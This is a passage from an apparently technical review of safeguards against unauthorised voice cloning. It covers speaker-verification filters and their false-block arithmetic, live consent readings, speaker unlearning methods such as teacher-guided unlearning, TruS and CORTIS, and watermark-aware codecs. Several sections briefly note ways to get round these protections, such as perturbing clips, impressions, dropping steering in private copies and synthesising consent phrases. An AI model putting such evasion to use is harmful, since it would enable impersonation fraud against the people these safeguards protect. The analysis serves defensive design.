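The best results look almost perfect. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports an error of 0.12% on the standard test from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos, and 0.55% on a harder version. The error on CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, was 4.67%.

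Networks make many more mistakes on less familiar recordings. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public networks on 9.15 million pairs of recordings, grouped into 11 conditions such as distance from the microphone, background noise and ageing. The best network, which has the same basic design as the one from Li and colleagues, had an average error of 9.96%. For the top five, error was around 26–27% when the two recordings came from different genres, such as an interview and a speech, and 20–22% in the tests of accents and dialects. Noise affected some networks far more than others. Two with the same design but different training data had errors of 6.5% and 23.5% on noisy, echoing recordings.

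A cloning filter has to work on short clips, because a generator may need only three seconds of speech. Across the 18 networks, the average error fell from 31.2% for half-second clips to 4.7% for three-second clips on VoxCeleb, and from 36.1% to 15.6% on CN-Celeb. *FineSpeaker* (2026) compared eight networks, including one designed for short clips. The table gives the lowest equal error rate among the eight.

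| Clip length | English (VoxCeleb) | Chinese (CN-Celeb) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 2 seconds | 1.6% | 13.8% |
| 1 second | 3.8% | 17.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 9.1% | 21.0% |

A filter would usually have long recordings of the protected person but only a short clip from the user. *DAME* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, using five seconds of speech to enrol each speaker and one second to test for a match. A standard network had an error rate of 4.3%, compared with 1.0% when both recordings were full length. A service can reduce these errors by refusing very short clips.

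Voices are harder to recognise in telephone speech than in most online video. The 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, used phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. The best single network in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) had an error of 6.47%.

Language can also cause recognition errors. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) reduced error to 2.18% on 40 languages by removing the parts of each embedding that changed when a speaker switched language. On 38 languages new to the system, the error was 8.40%, and it was almost two percentage points higher when the different-speaker pairs shared a language than when they did not. The network was apparently still treating a shared language as partial evidence of a shared voice, which would make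 false blocks more likely for people who speak the same language as a protected person.

Emotion can also make a voice harder to recognise. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) found an average error of 8.3% when both recordings were neutral and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. The gap is more informative than the exact figures, because the averages include five networks not specifically trained to recognise speakers and the researchers could not verify all the details of their data. A politician enrolled from calm interviews might be hard to recognise in a clip from an angry rally.

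Equal error rates also tend to make a filter look more accurate than it would be in use, because researchers calculate them after seeing the scores, with the cutoff that makes false matches and missed matches equally frequent on each test. A working filter needs one cutoff, chosen in advance, that suits phone calls, podcasts and shouting.

### What happens as the list grows

A speaker verification system makes one comparison, but a filter makes one for every entry on its list, and any of them can produce a false block. Suppose that a comparison with the wrong person produces a match with probability f. The chance that an innocent clip gets past all N entries is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times, if the comparisons are independent. The chance of a false block is therefore

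1 − (1 − f)^N

If a filter makes one false match in every thousand comparisons (f = 0.001), it would block 9.5% of innocent clips with a list of 100 protected voices and 63% with a list of 1,000. To protect 10,000 people while blocking only 1% of innocent clips, it would need a rate of one false match in a million (f = 0.000001).

The comparisons are not independent, because someone with a common kind of voice may resemble many people on the list, while someone with an unusual voice resembles nobody. The total number of false blocks would then be lower than the formula predicts, but the same people would be refused repeatedly. The value of f is also an average, and it varies widely between pairs of speakers, since two men with the same accent are much easier to confuse than a man and a woman.

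An operator can reduce f by raising the cutoff, but then more protected voices will get through. The equal error rate doesn't show how many more, because it is measured where false matches and misses are equally likely, and a large list needs false matches to be far less likely than misses. An f that low is also hard to measure. The *OpenSVBench* tests contain about eight million different-speaker pairs, so a network with f = 0.000001 would make only about eight false matches.

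### Protected voices are rare among requests

As with banknotes in Photoshop, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones when few requests involve protected voices. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them to clone protected voices. A filter that misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would make 950 correct refusals and 9,990 wrong ones.

| | Requests | Refused | Allowed |
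|---|---|---|---|
| Protected voice | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Any other voice | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the refusals are correct, so the filter is worth having only if stopping one attempted impersonation justifies refusing between ten and eleven innocent requests. That may be reasonable to stop a fraud that would take a family's savings, but harder to justify to stop a joke. The company also loses customers when the filter blocks innocent requests, while strangers suffer most of the harm when it misses an impersonation.

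The rate of false blocks would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the refusals to be correct. With a list of 1,000 voices, that again means about one false match per million comparisons.

Shangguan and colleagues calculated a related measure for a much easier case, in which one pair in 20 is a true match and both kinds of mistake count equally. A system that never reported a match would score 1. The best network averaged 0.36, so it made about a third as many mistakes as that system would. Protected voices are 50 times rarer in the example above, where the filter makes 10,040 mistakes, compared with 1,000 if there were no filter.

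### A filter tested on a voice generator

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested their filter with StyleTTS2, and it performed poorly. The filter scored each clip using a network called WavLM and replaced any that scored above the default cutoff of 0.86 with a clip from a randomly chosen retained speaker (someone not on the protected list).

With only one person to protect, the filter must have replaced nearly every voice, including those it should have left alone. The average similarity between reference clips and the resulting speech fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for the protected person and from 0.87 to 0.63 for retained speakers.

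The researchers then tried an ideal filter, giving it the speaker's identity for each clip. It replaced only the protected person, so similarity stayed at 0.87 for retained speakers and fell to 0.63 for the protected one.

They summarised the difference as the area under the curve. Here, this is the probability that a randomly chosen clone of a retained speaker is closer to its reference clip than a randomly chosen output for a protected speaker is to its own. A value of 0.5 means the filter treats both groups alike, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The real filter scored 0.50 and the ideal one 0.90. The results were almost the same with 15 and 100 protected speakers, at 0.51 and 0.49 for the real filter and 0.91 for the ideal one. Replacing the voice is therefore an effective way to refuse, but the real filter failed to recognise whom to refuse.

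However, this test used only one network and one cutoff, and both were probably bad choices. A network from the same WavLM family came 17th of 18 in *OpenSVBench*, with an average error of 25.16%. The filter also kept every recording of the protected person as a separate entry, so even a list of one person gave it many chances to make a mistake. A stronger network with a carefully chosen cutoff should do much better, but Lertpetchpun and colleagues did not test one. They also did not ask people to listen to the results.

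The replacement voice may also resemble somebody else on the list. With 100 protected speakers, the output's similarity to the closest of the others averaged 0.94, well above the cutoff. The ideal filter scored the same, so better recognition of the original speaker would not help. The operator would have to choose replacement voices unlike anyone's on the list, or return an error message instead.

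### Voices are not like banknotes

A person's voice changes with mood, health, age and microphone, whereas banknotes of one design are nearly identical. Each voice added to a protected list also makes false refusals more likely, because a stranger might happen to resemble it. New banknote designs don't cause this problem for copiers, because they carry the same five circles that copiers already look for.

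Some people can also change their voices on purpose. *Speech After Gender* (2024) tested two speaker verification systems on recordings of people who each used several very different voices. As two recordings of the same person became less alike, the systems' accuracy fell towards zero. The paper attributes this to the false assumption that the texture of a person's voice is fixed. Listeners without special training made similar mistakes.

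The opposite problem is that different people can sound alike. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) found 216 pairs of different people that all the winning systems of 2022 and 2023 classified as the same person. The organisers checked the pairs by hand and found no labelling errors. Better networks may eventually separate some of these pairs, but combining the winning systems would not have helped, since they all got these pairs wrong.

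Voice recognition can also confuse relatives. According to *Sok* (2024), a survey of the security of voice-controlled systems, identical twins have got into each other's accounts by passing voice checks. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) points out that standard tests hide this weakness because they average over millions of pairs, very few of which are related.

Most relatives' voices are probably not that hard to tell apart. Mishra and Kinnunen also used speaker recognition networks to guess whether two different people were related, and the best network without extra training had an error of 39.7%, compared with 50% for chance. Its scores were therefore only slightly higher for relatives than for strangers. The risk is likely to be greatest for twins and for brothers or sisters of similar age, who might be unable to clone their own voices because a famous sibling's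 voice is protected.

An impressionist could cause a false match or a missed one. The filter might block a comedian's recording of their own voice because it sounds like a protected politician's, even though the comedian may have a right to parody. An impression could also convince listeners but score below the filter's cutoff, since people recognise a familiar figure partly by phrasing and catchphrases, which the filter may ignore.

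The filter also can't identify who is making the request. If a protected actor were losing the ability to speak and wanted to clone their own voice, the filter would recognise the voice correctly and refuse. It would also refuse a studio that had the actor's written permission. Any useful system needs a way for protected people to make exceptions, which means checking identity or consent as well as likeness.

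People who want to get past the filter can alter the clip, as Photoshop users altered pictures of banknotes. Noise and distortion lower the similarity score, and researchers have shown that changes designed for the purpose can cause errors in speaker recognition systems. Crude changes may also make the clone worse, because the generator copies the voice from the same damaged clip, but carefully designed ones might not. The operator can make it harder to find changes that work by limiting repeated attempts and hiding the scores.

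### Checking the finished speech

A second filter could compare the generated speech with the list of protected voices. It would catch recognisable clones made from altered clips that got past the input filter. It would also work for fine-tuned models that store a voice and need no reference clip. The operator controls how long and clean the generated speech is, which should make recognition easier than with a user's three-second recording.

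But an output check makes the same number of comparisons, so it has the same problems with long lists and rare targets. If the service refuses whenever either check finds a match, adding the second check may increase the number of false blocks and cannot reduce it.

A filter that needs three seconds of speech to recognise a voice also works badly with live speech. Alania-2, a Turkish voice generator developed for uses such as telephone assistants, starts playing a clone about a tenth of a second after the request (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026). The filter would have to delay every reply or interrupt after the listener had already heard the voice. The delay would hardly matter for an audiobook or a video.

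### Asking the speaker instead

A live consent check doesn't need a list of protected voices. The service asks the person whose voice it will clone to read a random phrase aloud, then compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. An old interview or voicemail won't contain the phrase, so a stolen recording alone is not enough to pass the check.

Alania-2 has such a check for its more accurate clones, which require at least a minute of speech. The speaker sees one of about three million sentences and has 15 minutes to read it aloud in a web browser. Speech recognition software confirms the words, and a speaker recognition network compares the voice with the recordings submitted for cloning.

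Saygili and colleagues report that their cutoff rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostors. They tested only 13 speakers, with 84 same-speaker pairs and 2,460 different-speaker pairs. One rejection among 84 pairs would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. The real rate of rejecting genuine readings could easily be several times higher, particularly for people with bad microphones or colds.

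The consent check can work with an ordinary network because it makes only one comparison. A filter has to compare each clip with every voice on its list. With the same 0.45% rate of false matches, it would block 36% of innocent clips if the list had 100 voices, and 99% if it had 1,000. The consent check also protects people who are not famous. Most victims of a family emergency scam would never have thought to put their relatives on a filter's list. Saygili and colleagues say they never store the speaker embeddings, whereas a filter has to keep embeddings of everyone it protects.

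Alania-2 does not generate the phrase during a pending check, but an impersonator could try to have another generator read it. A service could shorten the time limit or look for signs of synthetic speech, though neither is certain to work. The impersonator would still need a second tool and a convincing clone, which is more trouble than many casual users would accept.

Live checks also exclude some of the people who need cloning most. Someone who can no longer speak can't read a new sentence aloud, even if hours of old recordings exist. The family of a dead actor can't provide a live reading of the actor's voice either. A person with slurred speech might fail because the software doesn't recognise the words or because the voice no longer matches earlier recordings. These cases need another form of proof, such as documents that staff examine, but impersonators can try to forge those too.

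For everyone else, the main drawback of a live reading is inconvenience, and companies may be reluctant to add that to a product whose appeal is speed. Alania-2 makes instant clones from 3 to 30 seconds of audio without requiring a live reading. Users only have to state that they have the speaker's consent. The developers acknowledge this gap and plan to add a live check.

A service could reduce the inconvenience by using the protected list to decide when to ask for a live reading. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 10,940 of a million requests. If the service asked for a reading only for those requests, instead of refusing them, 99% of users would not be asked for one. If the 9,990 innocent users who were flagged were all cloning their own voices, and the check worked as well as Saygili and colleagues report, it would refuse only about 50 of them. About four of the 950 flagged impersonators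 would pass by reading in their own voices. The 50 impersonators the filter missed would still get through, and so would anyone cloning a person not on the list.

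## Can the ability to copy one person be removed from the model itself?

Speaker unlearning is meant to build the refusal into the model itself, so that there is no separate filter to remove.

Leaving a person's recordings out of the training data does not remove a model's ability to copy their voice, as Kim and colleagues found when they retrained VoiceBox without the recordings of ten of its readers. Training the original model further on everyone else's recordings did little better, reducing the average similarity between those ten readers and their clones only from 0.708 to 0.675.

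They also tried two standard ways of making a model depart from what it has learned. The first reverses normal training for protected speakers, adjusting the model's weights to increase its error on their recordings instead of reducing it. The second rewards the model for departing from its original output whenever it receives a protected clip. Neither method limits how far the model should depart, and both made it worse at copying everyone, as the table shows.

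| Method | Similarity, protected speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word errors, protected speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Recordings left out | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Reversed training | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Reward for departing | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

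The reward method scored well for protected speakers (0.179), but speech recognition software got almost half the words wrong, which suggests that the model had learned to produce noise when given a protected clip. The last two methods in the table, which Kim and colleagues designed, avoid this by training the model to produce a different voice instead.

### How teacher-guided unlearning works

Teacher-guided unlearning uses the fact that VoiceBox can speak without a reference clip, in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. The original model acts as the teacher, and a copy of it, the student, is the one that changes:

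1. The teacher receives a text without a clip and reads it in a random voice.
2. The student receives the same text with a protected person's clip.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its output moves closer to the teacher's.
4. In between, the student practises on retained speakers in the ordinary way, so that it doesn't lose the ability to copy them.

The forgetting loss, slightly simplified, measures how far v, the direction in which the student changes the unfinished spectrogram, is from the direction that leads to the teacher's speech:

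L_forget = average of |(x̄ − x₀) − v(w, t, y, c)|²

Here x₀ is random noise, x̄ is the teacher's speech, y is the text and c is the protected clip. The unfinished spectrogram w is a blend of the two, (1 − t)x₀ + t x̄, so the straight route from noise to speech has the direction x̄ − x₀. The loss is small when the student heads for the random voice even though it has the protected person's clip. For retained speakers, the loss L_retain has the same form, except that x̄ is a real recording of the person in the clip. The total is

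L = 0.2 L_retain + 0.8 L_forget

These weights favour forgetting, but protected speakers supply only about a fifth of the training samples.

The simpler sample-guided method joins a protected speaker's recording to someone else's and trains the model to fill in the second part. VoiceBox normally fills a gap using the speech on both sides of it, but here it has speech on only one side. Kim and colleagues think this is why the method damaged the copying of retained speakers much more.

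### How well it worked on VoiceBox

After teacher-guided unlearning, protected speakers' similarity was 0.169, about what two different people might score. Retained speakers' similarity fell by less than 3%. The 25 listeners' ratings showed the same pattern as the network's scores. Their ratings of how closely the output resembled the protected person's clip fell from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5, while the ratings for retained speakers did not fall. They rated speech made from protected clips slightly worse in quality than the original model's, by 0.45 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

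To get this result, Kim and colleagues ran the unlearning for 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original model. They also tried a run of only 10,000 steps on a VoiceBox model trained on a different collection of audiobooks. This shorter run reduced the protected speakers' similarity from 0.503 to 0.184, but it also reduced the retained speakers' similarity by 10%, from 0.610 to 0.548.

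Most people who ask for protection will not be in a model's training data. Kim and colleagues tested this case with one speaker who was absent from the training data, and unlearning reduced the similarity between the model's output and that person's voice from 0.678 to 0.186. The method still needs recordings of each speaker, about 15 minutes in the main experiment. A politician could easily supply that much, and so could most other people if they were willing to read aloud.

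### Has the model lost the voice?

Unlearning one person's voice could also stop a model from cloning people who sound similar. Kim and colleagues tested this with clips of retained speakers that scored above 0.40 in similarity to at least one protected clip. Similarity between these speakers and their clones was 0.637 before unlearning and 0.622 after, about the same small loss as for retained speakers in general.

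The selected voices were unusually similar to protected ones, but probably not similar enough to be the hardest cases. The same group later used this network to score 200 pairs of real recordings (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*). Apart from extreme cases, pairs from different speakers scored up to 0.32 and pairs from the same speaker scored 0.46 or more. A clip at 0.40 falls between these ranges, while a twin might score well inside the same-speaker range. An average can also hide a few people whom the model now copies badly.

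Even so, the unlearned model did better than a filter could with the same scores. It copied these clips almost as well as it had before unlearning, while a filter with a cutoff of 0.40 would have refused all of them.

The same result shows that the model hasn't lost the protected voice in any strong sense, because it can still produce voices close to it when the clip comes from somebody else. Training has taught the model to recognise certain clips and respond to them differently, like a filter inside the network. An impressionist's recording might therefore still produce a useful likeness, and so might a clip of the protected person that had been altered enough that the model no longer recognised the speaker. Kim and colleagues report no test of either approach.

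VoiceBox has a guidance setting that controls how strongly the output follows the text and the clip. Switching guidance off raised the protected speakers' similarity from 0.169 to 0.265, which is still in the range for different people, and also made the copies of retained speakers worse. But whoever runs the model chooses this setting, so a developer would need to test the protection at every value a user might try.

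### Steering the model as it runs

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes TruS, a method built for the open-source voice generator F5-TTS. TruS alters the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next while it generates speech. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model doesn't need retraining.

TruS first runs the model on clips from 30 retained speakers and averages the activations at each layer and each step of generation. This average, P, represents a voice belonging to nobody in particular. When the model receives a protected clip, TruS compares its activations X with the average and calculates the direction in which they differ:

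S = (X − P) / |X − P|

It then removes the part of X that lies in this direction:

X′ = X − α (X · S) S

The product X · S measures how far the activations extend in the direction S. Setting α = 1 would remove that part exactly. Lee and colleagues used α = 1.2, which removes it and adds a fifth of it in the opposite direction. They applied the formula only at layers and steps where the protected clip differed enough from the average, because changing every layer caused more word errors and added little protection.

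Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in F5-TTS's training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. One clip of the protected person is enough, and an operator could add someone to the list immediately. Clarity fell only slightly. Word errors rose from 2.0% to 3.3% for the speakers outside the training data and did not rise for the others.

Lee and colleagues did not measure whether TruS harms retained speakers. It appears to do no harm because they steered the model only when they knew the clip came from a protected speaker, and reported the unmodified model's scores for everybody else. In practice, the system would have to compare each clip with stored embeddings of the protected speakers, so, like an input filter, it would wrongly block some speakers and miss some protected ones. Anyone running a private copy of the model could also leave the steering out.

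If the system could recognise protected speakers perfectly, replacing their clips with somebody else's would hide the voice better than steering. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested such an ideal filter on StyleTTS2, and its output was no closer to the protected person's voice than an average stranger's would be. Steering might still be preferable where the speaker's emotion matters, as in dubbing. On a set of acted emotional recordings, TruS reduced the emotional similarity between clip and output only from 0.732 to 0.723. But the unmodified model's voice similarity on those recordings was just 0.217, so by this measure there was little likeness for TruS to remove.

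### Why the results disagree

Lee and colleagues also rebuilt teacher-guided unlearning for F5-TTS, using the original developers' code, but it worked far less well than on VoiceBox. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, the protected speakers' similarity score fell from 0.657 to 0.510, a 22% reduction compared with 76% on VoiceBox. The retained speakers' score also fell, from 0.678 to 0.549.

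Part of the gap could come from measurement, since the two groups used different speaker recognition networks. But Lee and colleagues' network can give very low scores to voices that don't match, since the sample-guided method scored 0.106 in their experiment. The teacher-guided method scored much higher, at 0.510. The sample-guided method also ruined the copying of retained speakers, whose score fell to 0.290.

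Another possibility is that the settings suited VoiceBox and needed more adjustment for a new model. Researchers who rerun a competing method usually have less reason to perfect it than its inventors did. F5-TTS was also trained on much more varied speech than audiobooks, which may make its voices harder to separate. Lee and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted the method to StyleTTS2 and also got weak results, so the strong results on VoiceBox, which come from a single research group, may be the exception.

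The comparison doesn't clearly favour TruS either. Its score of 0.477 came from averaging 30 retained speakers. The protected speakers scored 0.535 when the average used 10 speakers and 0.525 when it used 50, both slightly worse than the teacher-guided method's 0.510. Lee and colleagues chose 30 after seeing these results.

A score of 0.48 probably leaves a recognisable likeness in at least some recordings. Lee and colleagues published no scores for real pairs of speakers and ran no listening tests, so the best evidence comes from other studies. On the network that Kim and colleagues used, 0.48 would be just inside the range for two recordings of one person, but Lee and colleagues used a network of a different design, ECAPA-TDNN. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) describes an experiment that used ECAPA-TDNN to score acted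 voices. Pairs from the same speaker scored about 0.47 and pairs from different speakers about 0.18. Acting lowers the score for pairs from the same speaker, so a score of 0.47 for ordinary speech would be a weaker match than these figures suggest, but still a much closer one than between two strangers.

The people in that experiment were 798 regular viewers of an online performer, and they were easier to fool than the network. When they heard the performer's voice paired with someone else's, 56% accepted the two as one person. The experiment used only one performer and one trial of each kind, but it suggests that listeners who expect to hear a certain person, an expectation fraudsters try to create, may accept a voice that a network would firmly reject.

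### From one protected speaker to a hundred

Kim and colleagues found almost no difference between protecting one, three and ten speakers on VoiceBox, with similarity scores for the protected speakers of 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested 1, 15 and 100 speakers on StyleTTS2 and found that protection weakened steadily as the number of speakers grew.

They retrained only the part of StyleTTS2 that produces its summary of voice and speaking style. When the model received a protected clip, they trained it to produce the summary of a randomly chosen retained speaker. In one version the target came from a copy of the original model, as in teacher-guided unlearning. In another, which usually worked better, it came directly from the encoder that StyleTTS2 uses to summarise recordings. They also tested both versions with an added penalty for staying close to protected voices:

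L_triplet = max(0, |z − z_target|² − |z − z_protected|² + 0.3)

Here z is the summary the model produces. The penalty is zero only when z is closer to the target than to the protected voice by at least a set margin.

The table gives the version with the highest area under the curve (AUC) for each number of speakers. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation between protected and retained speakers, and 1 means complete separation. Before unlearning, protected speakers scored 0.88 and retained speakers 0.87, with word errors just under 3%.

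| Protected speakers | Best AUC | Similarity, protected | Similarity, retained | Word errors, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.9% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.3% |

With one protected speaker, the best version separated the groups better than the ideal filter, which had an AUC of 0.90. It did this partly by making the speech worse. Word errors nearly tripled, and an automatic estimate of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the summary outside the range of natural voices, so the later stages of StyleTTS2 can't turn it into normal speech. Without the penalty, the speech stayed clear but the AUC was only 0.79.

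Garbled output may be an acceptable refusal when the clip is of a protected person. It would be worse if the model mistook someone else for a protected speaker, though word errors for retained speakers barely changed in this test.

With 100 speakers, the best version had an AUC of 0.64, while the ideal filter still had 0.91. At 0.64, a randomly chosen output for a protected speaker would be a closer copy than one for another speaker 36% of the time. The model had also become noticeably worse at copying everyone else. The direct adaptation of teacher-guided unlearning had almost no selective effect, with an AUC of 0.53.

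Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding. The model represents voices as points in a space, and each protected voice needs a region around it where the model behaves differently. A hundred of these regions overlap with one another and with the voices the model should still copy. Pushing the output away from one protected voice can push it towards another.

Crowding may not be the whole explanation. Every version was trained for 60,000 steps, with protected clips making up about half of the training, so each person in the group of 100 got about a hundredth of the training that the single speaker did. Longer training might recover some of the loss, but the researchers did not try it.

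They also measured whether the output resembled someone else on the protected list. Its average similarity to the closest other protected speaker was 0.91 with 15 speakers and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100, all above the network's cutoff of 0.86. The unmodified model scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the same test, so most of the resemblance was there before unlearning, and the training did not remove it. Either someone on a list of that size will sound similar to almost any voice, or the network is poor at telling people apart.

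An earlier version of *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2026) reported "strong privacy for up to 15 speakers". The revised version limits that claim to the similarity between an output and its own reference clip, and describes an output's resemblance to other protected speakers as an unsolved problem.

Protecting people outside the training data was somewhat easier. With one speaker to protect, teacher-guided unlearning with the penalty reached an AUC of 0.92 and kept word errors at about 3%. With 15, the best AUC was 0.81, but that version got 18% of the words wrong. The best version that kept its speech clear had an AUC of 0.78, close to the 0.77 for speakers in the training data.

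Like the filter test, these experiments used only StyleTTS2 and one WavLM network. No people listened to the results, so nobody knows whether a clone with a similarity of 0.74 would fool a relative of the speaker. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also did not try to recover the protected voices by training the altered model further.

### Removed voices can come back

Requests for protection would arrive one at a time, over years, and Kim, Kang and colleagues found that teacher-guided unlearning fails in this situation. They removed one speaker from VoiceBox, deleted the recordings, and then removed a second speaker from the resulting model. The first removal lowered the first speaker's similarity from 0.721 to 0.164, but the second raised it back to 0.612. A third removal brought back the second speaker as well, at 0.546.

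Removed voices return because of the training on retained speakers that keeps the model useful. This training rewards faithful copying of whoever is in the clip, and a zero-shot model generalises that behaviour to people it isn't being trained on. Once the first person's recordings are gone, nothing in the training teaches the model to make an exception for them. Ordinary updates, such as training the model on a new language, might unintentionally bring voices back in the same way.

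Kim, Kang and colleagues designed a method called CORTIS to prevent this. It first chooses which of the model's weights may change, by scoring each of them:

score = (F_new + ε) / (max(F_retained, F_earlier) + ε)

F_new estimates how much a weight matters for forgetting the new person. F_retained estimates how much it matters for copying retained speakers, and F_earlier estimates how much it matters for forgetting people removed earlier. ε is a small constant. Training can change only the top 30% of weights, so it mostly avoids the weights that earlier removals depend on.

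Some overlap remains, so CORTIS also restricts how the chosen weights can move. It records the main directions in which training pushed the weights during earlier removals and stores them as the columns of a matrix U. It then subtracts from every new change δ the part that lies along those directions:

δ ← δ − U Uᵀ δ

The new training can still change the weights, but only in directions at right angles to the stored ones. Both parts of the method are needed. When Kim, Kang and colleagues left out the second part, the first two speakers' scores returned to 0.334 and 0.397 after three removals.

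The table follows the first speaker they removed.

| Speakers removed so far | First speaker, teacher-guided | Retained, teacher-guided | First speaker, CORTIS | Retained, CORTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.624 | 0.162 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.185 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.603 | 0.582 | 0.172 | 0.557 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.178 | 0.527 |

After five removals with CORTIS, all five speakers scored below 0.2, well within the range for different people. But the retained speakers' score had fallen by 19% from its original 0.649. Kim, Kang and colleagues treat anything under 0.46 as a failure to preserve the model. At the average rate of loss over the five removals, the score would fall below 0.46 after about three more. Most of the loss came with the first two removals, and at the slower rate since then, it would take about eight more. Five removals are too few to show which rate would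 continue, or whether the decline would level off.

The five speakers were also easy to tell apart, with no pair having a similarity score above 0.233. The experiment therefore shows that removals can last when voices are far apart, but it does not address the crowding problem. It used only VoiceBox, and nobody deliberately tried to recover the removed voices.

A developer could also solve the problem by keeping everyone's recordings and removing all the speakers together whenever a new one is added. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject this because their method is meant for people exercising a legal right to have their data erased, and a company can hardly honour that right while storing the data indefinitely. The objection is weaker for an actor who wants protection and agrees to let the company keep the recordings. The main obstacle is then computing time. Removing three speakers together took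 87.5 hours on two graphics processors, while CORTIS needed 3.5 hours to add the third speaker to the two already removed.

If the company deleted the recordings, it would also have to ask each protected person for new ones when it releases a new model. The new model can copy people it has never heard, including everyone removed from the old one, so the company has to remove them all again.

### The size of a real list

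A list of protected voices for one profession in one country could easily exceed 1,000 people. Kato collected recordings of 1,168 professional voice actors in Japan, from a directory with 1,839 entries. The largest unlearning test covered 100 speakers, and the only method shown to keep earlier voices removed as more are removed has been tested on five.

Computing time would not rule out a list of that length. CORTIS takes 3.5 hours per speaker on two processors, so removing 1,168 speakers one after another would take about 170 days. A company could shorten this by removing people in groups or using more hardware. It is less clear whether the model could still copy anyone well by the end.

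Actors may also be harder to separate than the audiobook readers used in most unlearning tests, because trained voices lie close together in the voice space. Kato tested how often speaker recognition networks confused one actor with another. The best combination of networks misidentified the speaker 2.6% of the time, several times the rate for comparable groups of ordinary speakers. When the recordings came from different sessions, the lowest error rate was 13.0%. With a standard network trained on English speech, about half the clones of people not on the list matched an actor who was on it. A network trained on Japanese voice actors reduced these false matches to between 1.5% and 10%.

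Kato studied recognition and did not alter a voice generator. But an unlearned model also has to distinguish protected speakers from everyone else, while remaining good at copying voices. If dedicated recognition networks confuse these actors, a generator is unlikely to tell them apart reliably.

Voice actors also perform in many styles. In an experiment Kato cites, ten actresses each read the same text as five different characters. A recognition network had an error rate of 2.6% when it compared recordings in one style and 25.1% when the styles differed. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their unlearned model on the same kind of audiobook reading, so their results don't show whether removing an actor's narrating voice would also protect the actor's character voices. If it didn't, the actor would have to supply recordings of every important role, and each role would take up more of an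 already crowded space.

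## Can a recording carry a mark that tells machines not to copy it?

A recording could carry an equivalent of the EURion constellation, though a voice itself can't. If speakers or publishers added a faint signal to recordings before releasing them, a generator could check for the signal instead of trying to recognise the person. That would avoid several problems with filters. Because everyone would use the same signal, protecting more people wouldn't cause more false blocks. A stranger who sounds like a protected actor could still clone their own voice from unmarked recordings. The actor could also keep an unmarked copy for a studio that has permission to clone the voice.

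### How software hides a mark in sound

An audio watermark is a signal too faint for people to notice but regular enough for software to find. AudioSeal, the system described in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), uses two neural networks. The first takes a recording x and computes a faint waveform w to add to it:

marked recording = x + w

The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the mark is present at each instant of the recording. The developers trained the two networks together and removed the mark from random stretches of the audio so the detector would learn to locate it in a longer clip. Some watermarks also contain a short binary message, such as a number identifying the owner.

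### A model that falls silent

*Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, August 2025) presents the voice generator that comes closest to a copier that refuses banknotes. Many generators read the reference clip with a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of codes and rebuilds the sound from them. The researchers put the watermark check in the codec because anyone with the code could delete a separate detector.

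Zhao and colleagues retrained the codec EnCodec to reproduce unmarked speech and to turn speech with an AudioSeal watermark into silence, using equal amounts of each. They then trained VALL-E, a zero-shot cloning model, to work with this codec. When a user supplies a marked clip, VALL-E receives codes for something close to silence and has little of the voice to copy.

| | Unmarked clip | Marked clip |
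|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the speaker | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word errors | 15% | 51% |
| Quality rating (out of 5) | 3.64 | 1.27 |
| Silence in the output | 17% | 57% |

The change did little harm to other users' results, since an ordinary VALL-E scored 0.88 for similarity and 3.74 for quality. The refusal mostly works by ruining the speech. It's unclear how much of the voice is left at a similarity of 0.74, because Zhao and colleagues gave no scores for pairs of different speakers.

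They also tried training VALL-E itself to reject marked clips, without changing the codec. This had almost no effect, probably because an ordinary codec discards much of the watermark before VALL-E receives the clip.

### What the mark survives

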